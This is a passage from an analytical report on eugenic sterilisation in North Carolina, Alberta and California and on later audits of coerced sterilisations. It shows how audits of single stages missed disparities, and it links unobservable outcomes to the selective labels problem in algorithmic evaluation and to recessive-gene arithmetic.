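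The disparity also grew. Black people had 39 of the 223 operations recorded by June 1935 in the board's table, which NCpedia's *Primary Source* reproduces. That is 17%, less than their share of the state's population in the 1960s, which was a quarter. UNC Libraries describes poor rural white girls as the main targets before the 1960s. By the later 1960s, according to the University of Vermont, Black people made up 60% of those sterilised. With 60% of the sterilisations and a quarter of the population, a Black resident was about 4.5 times as likely to be sterilised as anyone else (60/25 divided by 40/75), though the university does not calculate this ratio itself.

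Totals for the whole programme hide this change. The North Carolina Governor's Task Force's *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (2012) states that 40% of all those sterilised were non-white and 85% were women or girls. Its age table covers 7,528 people, of whom 2,990 were between 10 and 19.

Even in 1935, when Black people accounted for a modest share of the operations, the board's table shows a large racial difference in the type of operation. It lists 26 castrations, 20 of them of Black people. These patients were presumably all men, since the board counted removal of the ovaries separately. Surgeons thus castrated 20 of the 28 Black men in the table (71%), giving the other eight vasectomies, and castrated 6 of the 16 white men (38%). The numbers are small, and the percentages do not appear in the original. But an auditor who counted all operations alike would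 not have noticed that Black men more often received the more drastic operation.

Price and Darity call the state's policy "racially biased and genocidal", which goes further than describing a disparity. The evidence that the policy was biased in effect is good, because the county pattern agrees with the individual records. "Genocidal" is a claim about purpose, which they base on the economist Irving Fisher's argument, decades earlier, that society should breed out people he considered inferior. They show that the county figures are what one would expect if officials had followed his reasoning.

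The figures would look much the same if officials had mainly wanted to cut welfare spending and had thought Black mothers the most likely to need welfare. The Conversation proposes a third motive, a backlash against desegregation, which was under way in the same years. All three explanations involve racism, but only the first requires an intention to reduce or eliminate the Black population. Counts of operations by county cannot distinguish between them. Establishing that intention would require evidence of what officials said to each other, such as letters or minutes.

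### Alberta: who was put forward

Alberta's programme had three steps. A hospital or training school first proposed a patient, which officials called presenting the case. A four-member Eugenics Board then decided whether to pass the case. If the board passed it, a surgeon could operate, though in many cases only after the patient or a relative had agreed.

Grekul, Krahn and Odynak (2004), in *Sterilizing the "Feeble-minded"*, listed all 4,785 people presented between 1929 and 1972, with dates and outcomes. For diagnosis, age and ethnic origin they relied on 861 surviving files, about one in five, because the provincial archives had destroyed the rest. Their database began as evidence for survivors suing the province. The case settled before trial, so no opposing expert tested the figures in court, but most of them are simple counts from government records.

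Women made up 31% to 42% of the residents of the main institutions but 54% of the people presented. In an average year, staff presented 4.8% of the women in their care and 2.4% of the men. Among those presented, women were also more likely than men to be sterilised (64% against 54%).

- disparity ratio for presentation = 0.048 / 0.024 = 2.0
- disparity ratio for operation after presentation = 64 / 54 = 1.2
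- disparity ratio for both together = 2.4

Grekul and colleagues call this a "two-stage gender bias" but do not multiply the ratios. Multiplying them gives a combined ratio of about 2.4, so a woman in one of these institutions was about 2.4 times as likely as a man to be sterilised in a given year.

The gap between women and men was narrower across Alberta's whole population than among people in institutions. Women were less likely than men to be in an institution, which partly offset their higher chance of being sterilised once there. In the 1930s there were 12.18 operations a year for every 100,000 women in the province and 6.39 for every 100,000 men, a ratio of 1.9. By the 1950s the ratio had fallen to 1.2. Both ratios are calculated here from the rates given in the original.

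Age and institution mattered at least as much as sex. People aged 15 to 19 were less than a tenth of the population but 27% of those presented. Many came from the Provincial Training School in Red Deer, which presented about 5% of its residents a year in both the 1930s and the 1960s. Over the same period, the mental hospital at Ponoka, which presented more people than any other institution, cut its annual rate from 8% to 1%. The board's minutes suggest that the training school's staff were keener to present people than staff elsewhere. In 1951 its superintendent proposed presenting children, and the board told him to wait until they reached adolescence.

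### Alberta: what the board did

The board passed 4,739 of the 4,785 cases (99%) and refused none. It put off 60 cases, later passed 14 of those, and never decided the other 46. It dealt with about 13 cases at a meeting, and Grekul and colleagues estimate that each got at most 13 minutes of discussion.

The original study does not report pass rates for separate groups, but the rates cannot have differed by much because only 46 cases were left undecided. If all 46 patients were men, the board would have passed 100% of the women and 97.9% of the men, a disparity ratio of 1.02. If all 46 were women, the ratio would be 0.98. These limits follow from the study's counts but do not appear in the study itself.

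An audit of the board's decisions alone would therefore have correctly found almost no disparity between women and men at that stage, even though women in the institutions were 2.4 times as likely as men to be sterilised. The board had in effect left the choice to the staff who presented cases, so an auditor who examined only the body with the legal power to decide would have missed the stage where most of the selection took place.

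North Carolina's board was a little more selective than Alberta's. INDY Week's *N.C. eugenics survivors seek justice* reports that it approved 90% of petitions, often within 15 minutes and without interviewing the person concerned. Its 10% refusal rate left more room for unequal treatment, but, as in Alberta, most of the selection had taken place before the board met.

### Alberta: whose consent was needed

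Only 60% of the people Alberta's board approved for sterilisation had the operation. Most of the others avoided it because nobody gave the required consent. Alberta's original law required consent from every patient, or from a relative if the patient was unable to decide. A 1937 amendment removed this requirement for anyone diagnosed as "mentally defective", roughly the same label as "feeble-minded".

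That diagnosis became the most important fact in a patient's file. When the board did not require consent, 89% of patients were sterilised, compared with 15% when it required only the patient's consent. The board required the patient's consent in 59% of the cases it approved at Ponoka, but in 1% of those at the training school in Red Deer, where nearly everyone had the diagnosis.

Among patients whose consent was required, women were also more likely to be sterilised than men (21% compared with 9%). Staff may have persuaded women more easily or put more pressure on them. Two doctors who presented patients wrote in 1937 that men were harder to convince, perhaps because of their "pride or vanity". The institutions had strong leverage because they controlled when a patient could leave.

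Superintendents also had considerable freedom when the law required no consent. In November 1950 the board let them decide whether to tell patients and parents before an operation, and whether to go ahead if they objected. At the same meeting it instructed a superintendent to try to convince a father who opposed his son's sterilisation. If the father still insisted on taking his son home without the operation, the superintendent was to warn him that he would be entirely responsible for any trouble the boy got into. Surgeons sterilised the son four months later.

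The consent rule most clearly affected Aboriginal people, a group that Grekul and colleagues define as including First Nations, Métis and Inuit patients. They made up 2% to 3% of Alberta's population but 6% of the people presented to the board, so they were two to three times as likely as other Albertans to be presented. The study does not give their share of the institutions' residents, so it cannot show how much of this disparity arose when officials committed people to the institutions and how much arose when staff chose which residents to present.

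From that point on, the surviving files show what happened to each group:

| Origin | Diagnosed "mentally defective" | Patient's consent required | Sterilised, of those presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal | 77% | 17% | 74% |
| Anglo-Saxon or "Canadian" | 55% | 38% | not published |
| Western European | 46% | 44% | 47% |
| Eastern European | 44% | 49% | 47% |
| Everyone presented | 55% | about 40% | 60% |

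The difference in consent conditions is enough to account for the gap between 74% and 60%. If 89% of patients with no consent condition and 15% of those with one had the operation, whatever their origin, then 76% of Aboriginal patients and 59% of all patients would have had it. This calculation is not in the study, and it ignores cases in which a relative also had to agree. It also fits Europeans less well, predicting 53% to 56%. But it suggests that the gap could have arisen without Aboriginal patients being treated differently after the board's decision. The decisive step was the diagnosis, which a doctor had made before the board saw the case and which took away their right to refuse.

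Across all stages combined, an Aboriginal person in Alberta was roughly 2.6 to 3.9 times as likely to be sterilised as anyone else in the province. Grekul and colleagues do not give this estimate, and its range reflects only uncertainty about the Aboriginal share of the population. The sample of Aboriginal patients is also small, at about 50 people (6% of 861 files), so the true share of these patients who had the operation could be from about 62% to 86%.

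The board could not have widened this gap much either. Even if none of the 46 undecided cases had been Aboriginal, it would have passed Aboriginal cases at only 1.01 times the rate for other cases.

Eastern Europeans were overrepresented among the people presented to the board, but once presented they were less likely than others to be sterilised. They were 19% of those presented but never more than 17% of the population, and the law researcher Timothy Christian, who studied 430 files in 1974, tentatively concluded that the board had targeted them. But the board required their consent more often than anyone else's, and fewer than half had the operation. By the later study's figures, they made up about 15% of the people sterilised, slightly below their highest share of the population, so Grekul and colleagues found no evidence of discrimination against them.

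For Aboriginal people, by contrast, the disparity grew over time. In *The Coercive Sterilization of Aboriginal Women in Canada*, Stote (2012) uses Christian's figures to show that their share of those sterilised rose steadily from 1939 and tripled between 1949 and 1959. It exceeded 25% in the programme's last years. Between 1969 and 1972, surgeons sterilised more First Nations and Métis people than people of British origin, the province's largest group.

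## Did anyone check the programmes, and what did the checks miss?

Several people checked the programmes, but few asked whether officials treated some groups more harshly than others. The most detailed early survey came from campaigners who wanted more sterilisation. In its records, Black and Mexican Californians were well over-represented among the people sterilised, yet the campaigners presented the survey as proof that the policy worked. In 1936 a committee of neurologists rejected much of the scientific case for compulsion, but California's hospitals kept sterilising people. Official inquiries into later abuses, which fell outside the eugenic laws, mostly looked at consent forms. The main exception is a 2022 US Senate investigation, which compared one doctor's work with that of other doctors.

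### The campaigners' survey

Ezra Gosney, a wealthy Californian citrus grower, read Laughlin's 1922 survey of sterilisation laws and asked him how to promote the operation in California. Laughlin told him to recruit a scientist. In 1925 Gosney brought in Paul Popenoe, a biologist who agreed with him that charity did harm by helping the "unfit" to have children. Popenoe toured the state's institutions and collected case histories and statistics, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Human Betterment Foundation*. Gosney set up the foundation in Pasadena in 1928 to publish this kind of research. *Sterilization for human betterment* (Gosney and Popenoe, 1929) summarised the results of 6,000 Californian operations.

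Popenoe had access that few outside auditors get, but he depended on the goodwill of the people he was studying. Wellerstein describes the foundation's leaders as outsiders with no power over any hospital, who wrote to superintendents mainly to get information for their reports. The superintendents might have stopped sending it after a hostile report, though there is no sign that the foundation's leaders wanted to write one.

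Stern (2005), in *Sterilized in the Name of Public Health*, revisited the figures from this survey and a follow-up about ten years later. Popenoe had classed most of the sterilised women as homemakers and most of the men as manual labourers. Immigrants made up 39% of the men and 31% of the women. The table compares two groups' shares of the people sterilised with their shares of California's population in 1920. Stern gives the shares but not the ratios.

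| Group | Share of population | Share of people sterilised | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican men | about 4% | 7% | 1.8 |
| Mexican women | about 4% | 8% | 2.1 |
| Black Californians | just over 1% | 4% | nearly 4 |

The ratios for Mexicans are probably too high, because their share of the population was growing in the 1920s, when most of the 6,000 operations took place. Norwalk State Hospital offers a better comparison. Mexicans were 7.8% of the patients it admitted between 1921 and 1930, and Stern writes that they were sterilised "at rates of" 11% for women and 13% for men, which seems to mean that they made up 11% of the women and 13% of the men sterilised there. If so, the disparity ratio was about 1.5 for women and 1.8 for men, although the admissions figure combines the sexes and there were only 380 Mexican patients. Admissions are also a better denominator than the census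 counts behind Novak and colleagues' ratios, because they are not affected by how long each patient stayed.

An auditor who counted only operations, however accurately, would have missed the deportation of many Mexican patients and recorded them as people the hospital had left alone. *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization* reports that by 1928 Mexican patients made up 47% of the people the Department of Institutions' deportation office had sent out of the state. Stern thinks the Mexican share of sterilisations would very likely have been higher without these removals.

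### How the campaigners read their figures

Popenoe knew that groups differed, but he took the differences as a reason for more sterilisation. In 1934 he and a colleague studied 504 households that had received public aid and reported that the Mexican families were the largest, averaging 5.2 living children. He concluded that the authorities should give every new charity case contraceptives and offer free sterilisation to selected patients who wanted it.

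Money was a large part of the argument. Gosney and Popenoe started from an Ohio study that put the state's spending on "defectives" in public institutions at $5 million a year. From this they estimated that the "civilized world" was spending $5 billion. The records of 6,000 Californian patients could not support that estimate.

The Human Betterment Foundation also used the survey to defend sterilisation against critics who feared it would encourage promiscuity. Its pamphlet for the public, *Human Sterilization*, reported that three-quarters of the "feeble-minded" girls had been "sex delinquents" before the operation, but that only one in 12 had been a sex offender after sterilisation and parole.

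This comparison is weak evidence even for the limited claim that sterilisation did not make matters worse. Superintendents chose which girls to parole and presumably favoured those they expected to behave. A girl on parole was also under supervision and may have been out for only a few months, whereas the "before" figure could cover her whole adolescence. Pregnancy was one of the main ways officials found out that a girl had had sex, and the operation removed that evidence, so the recorded rate could have fallen a long way even if the girls' behaviour had not changed. A fairer test would have compared them with similar girls whom the institutions paroled without sterilising.

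A 1930 paper from the same research, *Eugenic Sterilization in California*, came close to identifying the problem of who gets into a sample. It describes 838 patients of a private psychiatrist on the Pacific coast. They came from better-off homes than the average Californian, and much better-off homes than the people sterilised in state hospitals. The paper warns that this does not mean mental illness was more common among the intellectually superior, since the practice attracted a select group of patients.

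Poor patients filled the state hospitals partly because richer ones could pay for private care, so a high proportion of labourers among the people sterilised is no evidence that labourers were more often ill. The private patients married at high rates, and those with completed families had three living children on average, but California's law did not cover them. The paper ends by suggesting that "further steps, voluntary or compulsory" were needed if such people ought not to become parents. Its findings equally support the conclusion that the state was applying compulsion only to people who could not afford a private doctor.

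The foundation's figures by sex looked reassuring, but they added all the years together and so did not show the shift, around 1926, from higher sterilisation rates among men to higher rates among women. Dickinson College's *Sterilization Practices* quotes a flyer that gives California's total up to January 1937 as 5,933 men and 5,551 women, so men were 52% of those sterilised.

### The safeguards the foundation described

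The foundation's pamphlet also assured readers that the system protected patients, but the surviving records are less reassuring. According to the pamphlet, hospitals rarely operated without relatives' consent, two state directors had to approve each case, and patients could appeal to the courts.

Hatch, the state official with a veto, approved every request that Laughlin printed, but those requests cannot give a true approval rate because Laughlin chose them and admired California's record. Hatch was badly placed to notice unequal treatment, because he saw requests one at a time and each file contained nothing about similar patients whom the superintendent had not chosen. To see that Stockton operated far more often than Agnews, someone would have had to add up the requests and compare the hospitals.

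Relatives' consent mattered less than the foundation implied. In *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization*, the historians Lira and Stern describe Minelva Orozco, the daughter of Mexican migrant workers. She had experienced poverty and rape before Los Angeles County officials sent her to the Pacific Colony institution at 15. In October 1936 the medical staff decided unanimously to sterilise her. Her parents refused on religious grounds, which seems to have delayed the operation for more than three years.

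Orozco escaped in early 1940. The superintendent then asked the state director for permission to sterilise her, so that he would have it on file when she came back, and complained that her parents had "refused to cooperate". The director approved the request four days later. The records do not show whether a surgeon ever operated. California's statute gave patients no right of appeal until 1951.

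The foundation backed bills in 1935 and 1937 to create a state eugenics board and extend sterilisation to more institutions. The University of Vermont notes that both failed. Such a board might not have been a stronger check, since Alberta's board passed 99% of its cases.

### The neurologists' review of 1936

The American Neurological Association carried out the most serious scientific review of the policy while it was in force, through a committee led by the Boston neurologist Abraham Myerson. In *Eugenical Sterilization* (1936), the committee examined existing research on heredity in mental illness, "feeble-mindedness", epilepsy and crime. It found no sound scientific basis for sterilising people because of immorality or defects of character, the traits that had counted against women such as Carrie Buck. It also rejected the claim that people with mental illness were having unusually many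 children.

Myerson and his colleagues thought sterilisation could be justified for selected patients with certain conditions, including Huntington's disease and some forms of "feeble-mindedness" that ran in families, provided that the patient or a guardian agreed. They recommended that any law should make sterilisation voluntary and cover private patients and people living at home as well as patients in state institutions. This would have dealt with the double standard that the foundation's own paper on private patients had revealed.

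The committee studied the theory behind the laws, so its report was little use for finding out how hospitals applied them. A hospital could have satisfied Myerson on heredity and still recommended Mexican patients for sterilisation more readily than others with the same diagnosis. The committee would have needed to count patients by group to detect this.

The committee's report had little practical effect. Georgia passed a sterilisation law the following year. California's annual number of operations peaked at 848 in 1939 and was still 818 in 1941. The state had recorded 11,484 operations by January 1937 and more than 15,000 by 1942, so at least 3,500 people were sterilised there in the years after the report came out. The committee had no authority over state hospitals, and superintendents such as Butler at Sonoma had already said that they did not much care whether a condition was hereditary.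 Evidence against the genetic theory was unlikely to stop a doctor who was operating for other reasons.

### Two lawsuits over federally funded operations

From the late 1960s, American doctors sterilised large numbers of poor women in ordinary hospitals and clinics, often with federal money for family planning. They did not act under the eugenic statutes. Many of the women had asked to be sterilised, but others had not, and some of those who had not asked sued.

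The best-known case concerned the Relf sisters, aged 12 and 14, whom doctors in Alabama sterilised in 1973 through a federally funded programme. Their mother, who could not read, signed a form with an "X", believing that it authorised contraceptive injections. In *Relf v. Weinberger*, Judge Gerhard Gesell found that officials had improperly pressured an "indefinite number" of poor people into sterilisation by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits. He remarked that "the dividing line between family planning and eugenics is murky", and estimated that 100,000 to 150,000 low-income women had been sterilised under federal programmes in recent years.

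Gesell could not say how many of those operations were coerced, because no agency had collected that information. But the lawsuit led to federal rules from 1974 that required a 72-hour wait between consent and operation, almost ended the sterilisation of anyone under 21, and made clinics tell patients that they would not lose their benefits if they refused.

In *Madrigal v. Quilligan*, ten Mexican-born women sued obstetricians at Los Angeles County's public hospital over sterilisations between 1971 and 1974. Most had signed consent forms, but did so under pressure while in labour or without understanding that the operation was permanent. At least one, Guadalupe Acosta, had signed nothing. Dolores Madrigal signed after a medical assistant told her, falsely, that her husband had already done so.

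Bernard Rosenfeld, a doctor who had trained at the hospital, had tried to measure the wider pattern. He recorded a 470% rise in elective sterilisations and a 742% rise in elective hysterectomies between July 1968 and July 1970. These percentages are hard to interpret without the numbers of operations behind them. In 1969 the obstetricians' national association had dropped a rule that a woman could have a voluntary sterilisation only if her age multiplied by her number of children came to at least 120. A 30-year-old with three children scored 90, so under the old rule doctors would have turned her away. Some of the rise could therefore have come from women who had wanted the operation all along. Comparing the hospital with others affected by the same rule change, and its Mexican patients with its other patients, would have helped to show how much of the rise the rule change explained.

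The judge who heard the case in 1978 treated it as a question of what each doctor believed and intended, so he could rule for the doctors without deciding whether the hospital sterilised Mexican women more often than others. He accepted that the women had suffered severely, but he blamed "a breakdown in communication" and found "no evidence of concerted or conspiratorial action". One witness, who had worked at the hospital as a medical student, testified that its head of obstetrics had spoken of showing "how low we can cut the birth rate" of Black and Mexican people in the county, but this did not persuade the judge.

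The women lost, but the case led to a requirement for bilingual consent forms. Art Torres, a state assembly member for part of Los Angeles, learned from the lawsuit that California's 1909 eugenic law was still in force, and he introduced the bill that repealed it in 1979.

### The Indian Health Service, 1976

Investigators could soon check sterilisations against the federal rules. In the early 1970s Native American women accused the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides their medical care, of sterilising them without proper consent. Senator James Abourezk of South Dakota asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. Its report, *Investigation of Allegations Concerning Indian Health Service* (1976), also covered medical research on Native Americans and the treatment of an eye disease.

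The investigators counted 3,406 sterilisations of women in four of the service's 12 areas between 1973 and 1976. They found poor record-keeping, consent forms that did not meet federal requirements, and sterilisations of women under 21 despite the court-ordered moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Government admits unauthorized sterilization of Indian Women* puts the number of under-21 sterilisations at 36, while Religion Online's *And Then There Were None* gives 35 and adds that the health service attributed five of them to "administrative error".

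The investigators did not find that anyone had coerced the women, but they had little chance of finding it because they reviewed records and did not interview the patients. Their reason was that people often misremember what they agreed to a few months earlier. That is a reasonable worry about medical details, but less convincing when a woman says that a nurse threatened to take her children away. The form in her file would look the same whether or not the nurse had threatened her.

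The inquiry also did not cover Montana, where the Northern Cheyenne reservation is. Bertha Medicine Bull, a member of the tribe, described two 15-year-old girls whose doctors had sterilised them during appendicitis operations without telling them or their parents. A check on the quality of consent forms might have missed these cases anyway if nobody had asked for consent.

People have since misread the figure of 3,406 in both directions. The National Library of Medicine states on its page that all these women were sterilised without permission, but the figure counts all the operations, and some of the women had surely chosen theirs. The opposite mistake is to assume that the investigators ruled out coercion because they made no finding of it. The figure is also not a selection rate. Calculating one would require the number of women of childbearing age in the four areas, and judging whether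 it was unusually high would require the rate among other women of similar age and income.

Connie Pinkerton-Uri, a Choctaw and Cherokee doctor, had estimated two years earlier that one in four Native American women had been sterilised without consent. We cannot tell from her figure or the official count how common coercion was. In 1977 more than 50 organisations met in Washington to press for better enforcement of the federal rules, and the following year the government issued new rules that extended the waiting period to 30 days.

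### California's women's prisons, 2014

In 2010 a legal organisation representing women in prison accused California of wrongly sterilising prisoners. Three years later the Center for Investigative Reporting reported that prison doctors had arranged at least 148 sterilisations between 2006 and 2010 without the required approval, and perhaps 100 more since the late 1990s. KQED reported that two state legislators then asked for an official audit.

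The California State Auditor (2014) identified 144 women sterilised by an operation on the fallopian tubes over eight financial years ending in June 2013. The journalists had counted slightly more over a shorter period, so the two totals must have come from different records or definitions. The auditor found faults in the consent process in 39 of the 144 cases (27%). KFF Health News' *Audit Questions Female Inmate Sterilizations In California* reports 27 cases with no evidence that the doctor had documented consent and 18 with a possible breach of the waiting period. If those two faults account for all 39 cases, six had both.

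The Los Angeles Times' *Audit questions whether 39 female inmates consented to sterilization* (2014) explains that the surgeon's signature certified that the waiting period had passed and that the patient was competent and understood the lasting effects, so a missing signature was more than a clerical error. But the form could not show why a woman had agreed. A prisoner who depended on the same medical staff for all her care might sign every page correctly and still feel that she had no choice. The other 105 cases were therefore free of the faults the auditor tested for, but they may not all have been voluntary.

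The auditor also noted that prison staff seldom asked for the official approval that a sterilisation required. Counting every sterilisation that lacked this approval would have put the number of irregular cases much higher than 39. California Healthline's *State Audit Uncovers Illegal Inmate Sterilizations in Recent Years* reports that the 39 cases involved 17 doctors and eight hospitals, so the consent failures were not limited to one careless surgeon.

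Referrals were far more concentrated. Reason reported that one doctor made two-thirds of the referrals from Valley State Prison, which had sent more women for the operation than any other prison. He told the journalists that the cost was small "compared to what you save in welfare paying for these unwanted children". Gosney and Popenoe had made a similar argument 85 years earlier. As in Alberta, an auditor who checked only the last stage, in this case the hospitals' forms, would have missed the doctor's role.

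The prison health service accepted the recommendations. On 12 September 2014 it told prison medical staff to leave the consent process to the hospitals, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2013-120 Recommendation 6 Responses* (2014). That month the state also banned sterilisation for birth control in its prisons. But the auditor had found that the operations were much rarer after January 2010, so most of the decline came before the journalists' investigation and the audit.

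### Immigration detention, 2022

In September 2020 a nurse at an immigration detention centre in Irwin County, Georgia, and several advocacy groups complained about medical care there, including what they feared was an alarming number of hysterectomies. After an 18-month inquiry, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Medical Mistreatment of Women in ICE Detention* in November 2022 (ICE is the federal agency that detains immigrants). The inquiry covered gynaecological procedures in general, most of which do not sterilise a patient.

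Investigators reviewed medical records with the help of outside doctors and spoke to some of the women. They also used the government's payment records to compare the centre's gynaecologist with every other doctor who had treated women in ICE detention. The centre held roughly 4% of the women ICE detained between 2017 and 2020, but its gynaecologist performed more than 90% of some procedures carried out on detained women nationwide, including one type of keyhole surgery. The subcommittee concluded that he appeared to have performed excessive and often unnecessary procedures. He denied wrongdoing.

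The payment records also showed only two hysterectomies at the centre, and the subcommittee could not substantiate the nurse's claim of mass hysterectomies. The nurse was right that something was badly wrong, but mistaken about which operation was involved. An inquiry that looked only at hysterectomies might have closed the case without finding the problem.

A doctor can be an outlier in such a comparison for a good reason, such as receiving difficult cases from other centres, so investigators still needed medical experts to read the files. Payment records also contain nothing about consent, which the subcommittee had to investigate through interviews and notes. But the comparison did not depend on the doctor's own paperwork being honest or complete, whereas the consent-form reviews of 1976 and 2014 largely did.

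ICE already held the payment records and could have made the same comparison before anyone complained. It stopped sending women to the gynaecologist after the complaint and moved its detainees out of the centre in 2021, more than a year before the subcommittee reported. California's prison health service also had claims data showing which prisoners had been sterilised. In both places, routine counts of procedures by doctor and by site could have revealed the problem years before a nurse, a lawyer or a journalist reported it.

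## Could anyone have tested whether "unfitness" predicted what it was said to predict?

The case for eugenic sterilisation combined three claims: that a diagnosis such as "feeble-minded" identified a real condition, that people inherited the condition, and that sterilising those who had it would make it rarer. Doctors at the time could have tested the diagnosis and, with more difficulty, the claim about heredity. By 1917 geneticists had worked out how slowly sterilisation would make a recessive trait rarer. But nobody could check a prediction about a sterilised patient's future children, because the operation prevented the patient from having any.

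### What evidence each claim needed

An institution could have tested its diagnoses by having two doctors examine the same patients separately, without seeing their files. Frequent disagreement would have meant the diagnosis depended heavily on the examiner. The doctors could also have checked whether patients struggled with things that low intelligence should make difficult, such as holding a job. The Virginia Colony already had some evidence of this kind. Priddy took a woman's ability to hold a job as a reason to sterilise and release her, although it was also a reason to doubt her diagnosis.

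Even a good intelligence test would not have shown that everyone with a low score had the same condition. Lionel Penrose, a British doctor, spent much of the 1930s studying patients at an institution in Colchester. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, describe his 1938 survey, in which he traced "mental deficiency" to a complex mix of genetic and environmental causes. If patients' conditions had different causes, no single prediction about their children could be right for all of them.

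Heredity was harder to test because relatives share homes as well as genes. Penrose noted that similar surroundings account for some of the resemblance between brothers and sisters, so the resemblance overstates the effect of genes. Studying children raised from infancy by other families would have been more informative. Carrie Buck's daughter made the honour roll, but one child's record is weak evidence about heredity.

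American eugenicists relied mainly on family trees. The psychologist Henry Goddard used them to argue that "feeble-mindedness" was recessive, meaning that a person develops it only if both parents pass on the gene. Later researchers found embellishment and fabrication in his work.

Other American studies had problems that a statistician could spot from the published data. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London accused the Eugenics Record Office of "fallacious methods of reasoning", according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. Heron did not oppose eugenics but thought bad research was holding it back. One of his objections, which the historian Diane Paul explains in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (2001), was that some of the data covered only families in which at least one child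 was "mentally defective".

Suppose 16 couples have two children each, and every child has a one-in-four chance of a condition. On average, eight of the 32 children (25%) will have it, and nine of the 16 families will have no affected child. A researcher who finds families through affected children will miss those nine. In the other seven families, eight of the 14 children (57%) will have the condition, so it will look far more common among siblings than it is.

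### The children nobody could observe

The usual way to test a prediction is to wait and see what happens. A superintendent who sterilised a woman because he expected her to have "defective" children or be a bad mother could never see her have a healthy child afterwards or raise one well, so he never had to count her as a mistake. These are unobserved outcomes, which nobody can know because the intervention prevented them or nobody looked.

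Computer scientists call the modern version the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues set it out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that defendant would have come to court. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty: the data for judging a new system come from the same decisions people hope to improve.

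Suppose that a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains 300. Someone then tries out a program on the records, and it flags 300 of the 1,000 as likely to miss their court date. The figures are invented:

| | Released by the judge | Of those, missed court | Detained by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the program | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 50 | 100 |

Among the released defendants the program looks useful, since 20% of those it flagged missed court, compared with 8% of the others. But two-thirds of the people it flagged were in jail. Perhaps none of the detained defendants would have missed court, or perhaps all of them would have. The true rates could therefore lie anywhere in these ranges:

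- flagged: from 20 / 300 = 6.7% to 220 / 300 = 73.3%
- not flagged: from 50 / 700 = 7.1% to 150 / 700 = 21.4%

The ranges overlap, so the records do not even establish that the flagged defendants were the riskier group.

An auditor can narrow the ranges only by assuming something about the people in jail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out assumptions that would give a single answer, namely that detained defendants resemble released ones with the same details on file, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The first assumption fails if the judge noticed something important that is not in the file. At the Sonoma State Home the second would also have been doubtful, because most patients were sterilised before parole and few similar patients left without the operation.

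Lakkaraju and colleagues' method uses differences between judges. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have jailed, so there is a record of what they do next. California had a comparable difference between Agnews and Stockton, two similar hospitals with very different sterilisation rates. An investigator could have traced children born later to patients whom Agnews had discharged without sterilising them.

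Alberta had an even better comparison group. About 1,900 of the people whom its board approved for sterilisation never had the operation, and any children they went on to have would have been evidence about the board's judgement. The comparison would have had flaws. Patients who could refuse had different diagnoses from those who could not, many may have stayed in institutions, and a discharged patient's child might do badly at school because the family was poor. Still, the results could have counted against the programme, whereas an investigator following up sterilised patients could not have learned how the children they never had would have turned out.

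Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery. If doctors withdraw life support, for instance, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. It uses specialists' guesses for the uncertain cases. In a eugenic programme, the specialists would have been the superintendents, whose own judgement needed testing.

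Child-protection hotlines have a similar gap in their records, because staff see the outcome only in cases they decide to take up. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this gap. Models trained on recorded outcomes became less accurate, but a model trained to imitate staff decisions was unaffected, because every decision was on record. A program trained to imitate Hatch, the California official who approved every request that survives in print, would have predicted his decisions almost perfectly, but its accuracy would have been no evidence about anybody's children.

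### How slowly a recessive trait disappears

Whether sterilisation would make a trait rarer is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose Goddard was right that one recessive gene causes "feeble-mindedness". Let q be the share of copies of the gene that are harmful. If people choose partners at random, a child gets two harmful copies, and so has the condition, with probability q². If 1% of people have the condition, q is 0.1. Another 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) carry one harmful copy without having the condition. These healthy carriers hold nine-tenths of the harmful copies, and sterilising everyone with the condition would not stop the carriers from passing them on.

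If nobody with the condition has children, all parents are either carriers or people with no harmful copy. Carriers pass on the harmful version half the time, so its frequency in the next generation is q(1 − q) / (1 − q²), which simplifies to q / (1 + q). Repeating the step gives a general formula:

- frequency after t generations = q / (1 + tq)

Squaring the result gives the share of people with the condition:

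| Generations | People with the condition | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 0.83% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 41% |
| 22 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 99% |

At 30 years a generation, 22 generations take 660 years and 90 take 2,700.

Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, published this kind of calculation in 1917 after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) gives his figures as 22 generations to get from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and another 68 to reach 1 in 10,000. In 1912, the American eugenicist Charles Davenport had promised that a single generation of segregation would reduce the number of "defectives" to "practically nothing".

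Opponents of sterilisation used Punnett's figures, but he was a committed eugenicist and did not think the goal hopeless. He proposed finding the healthy carriers and restricting their reproduction too. He had started from an estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were "feeble-minded". That would make about one person in ten a carrier, according to this report's calculation from the formula, not Punnett's.

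In 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher replied, using the same mathematics, that on Punnett's assumptions the condition would become 17.4% rarer in one generation and over 40% rarer in three. Both men were right about the arithmetic, but Punnett had asked how long it would take to make the condition very rare, while Fisher asked how much good one generation of sterilisation would do. The 17.4% figure assumes that 1 in 100 people have the condition at the start. If 3 in 1,000 have it, the formula gives a fall of only 10%.

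Fisher also thought Punnett was wrong to assume random mating. If people with the condition tended to have children with each other, more of the harmful copies would be in affected people and sterilisation would work faster. The argument is sound, but Fisher relied on Goddard's data for evidence.

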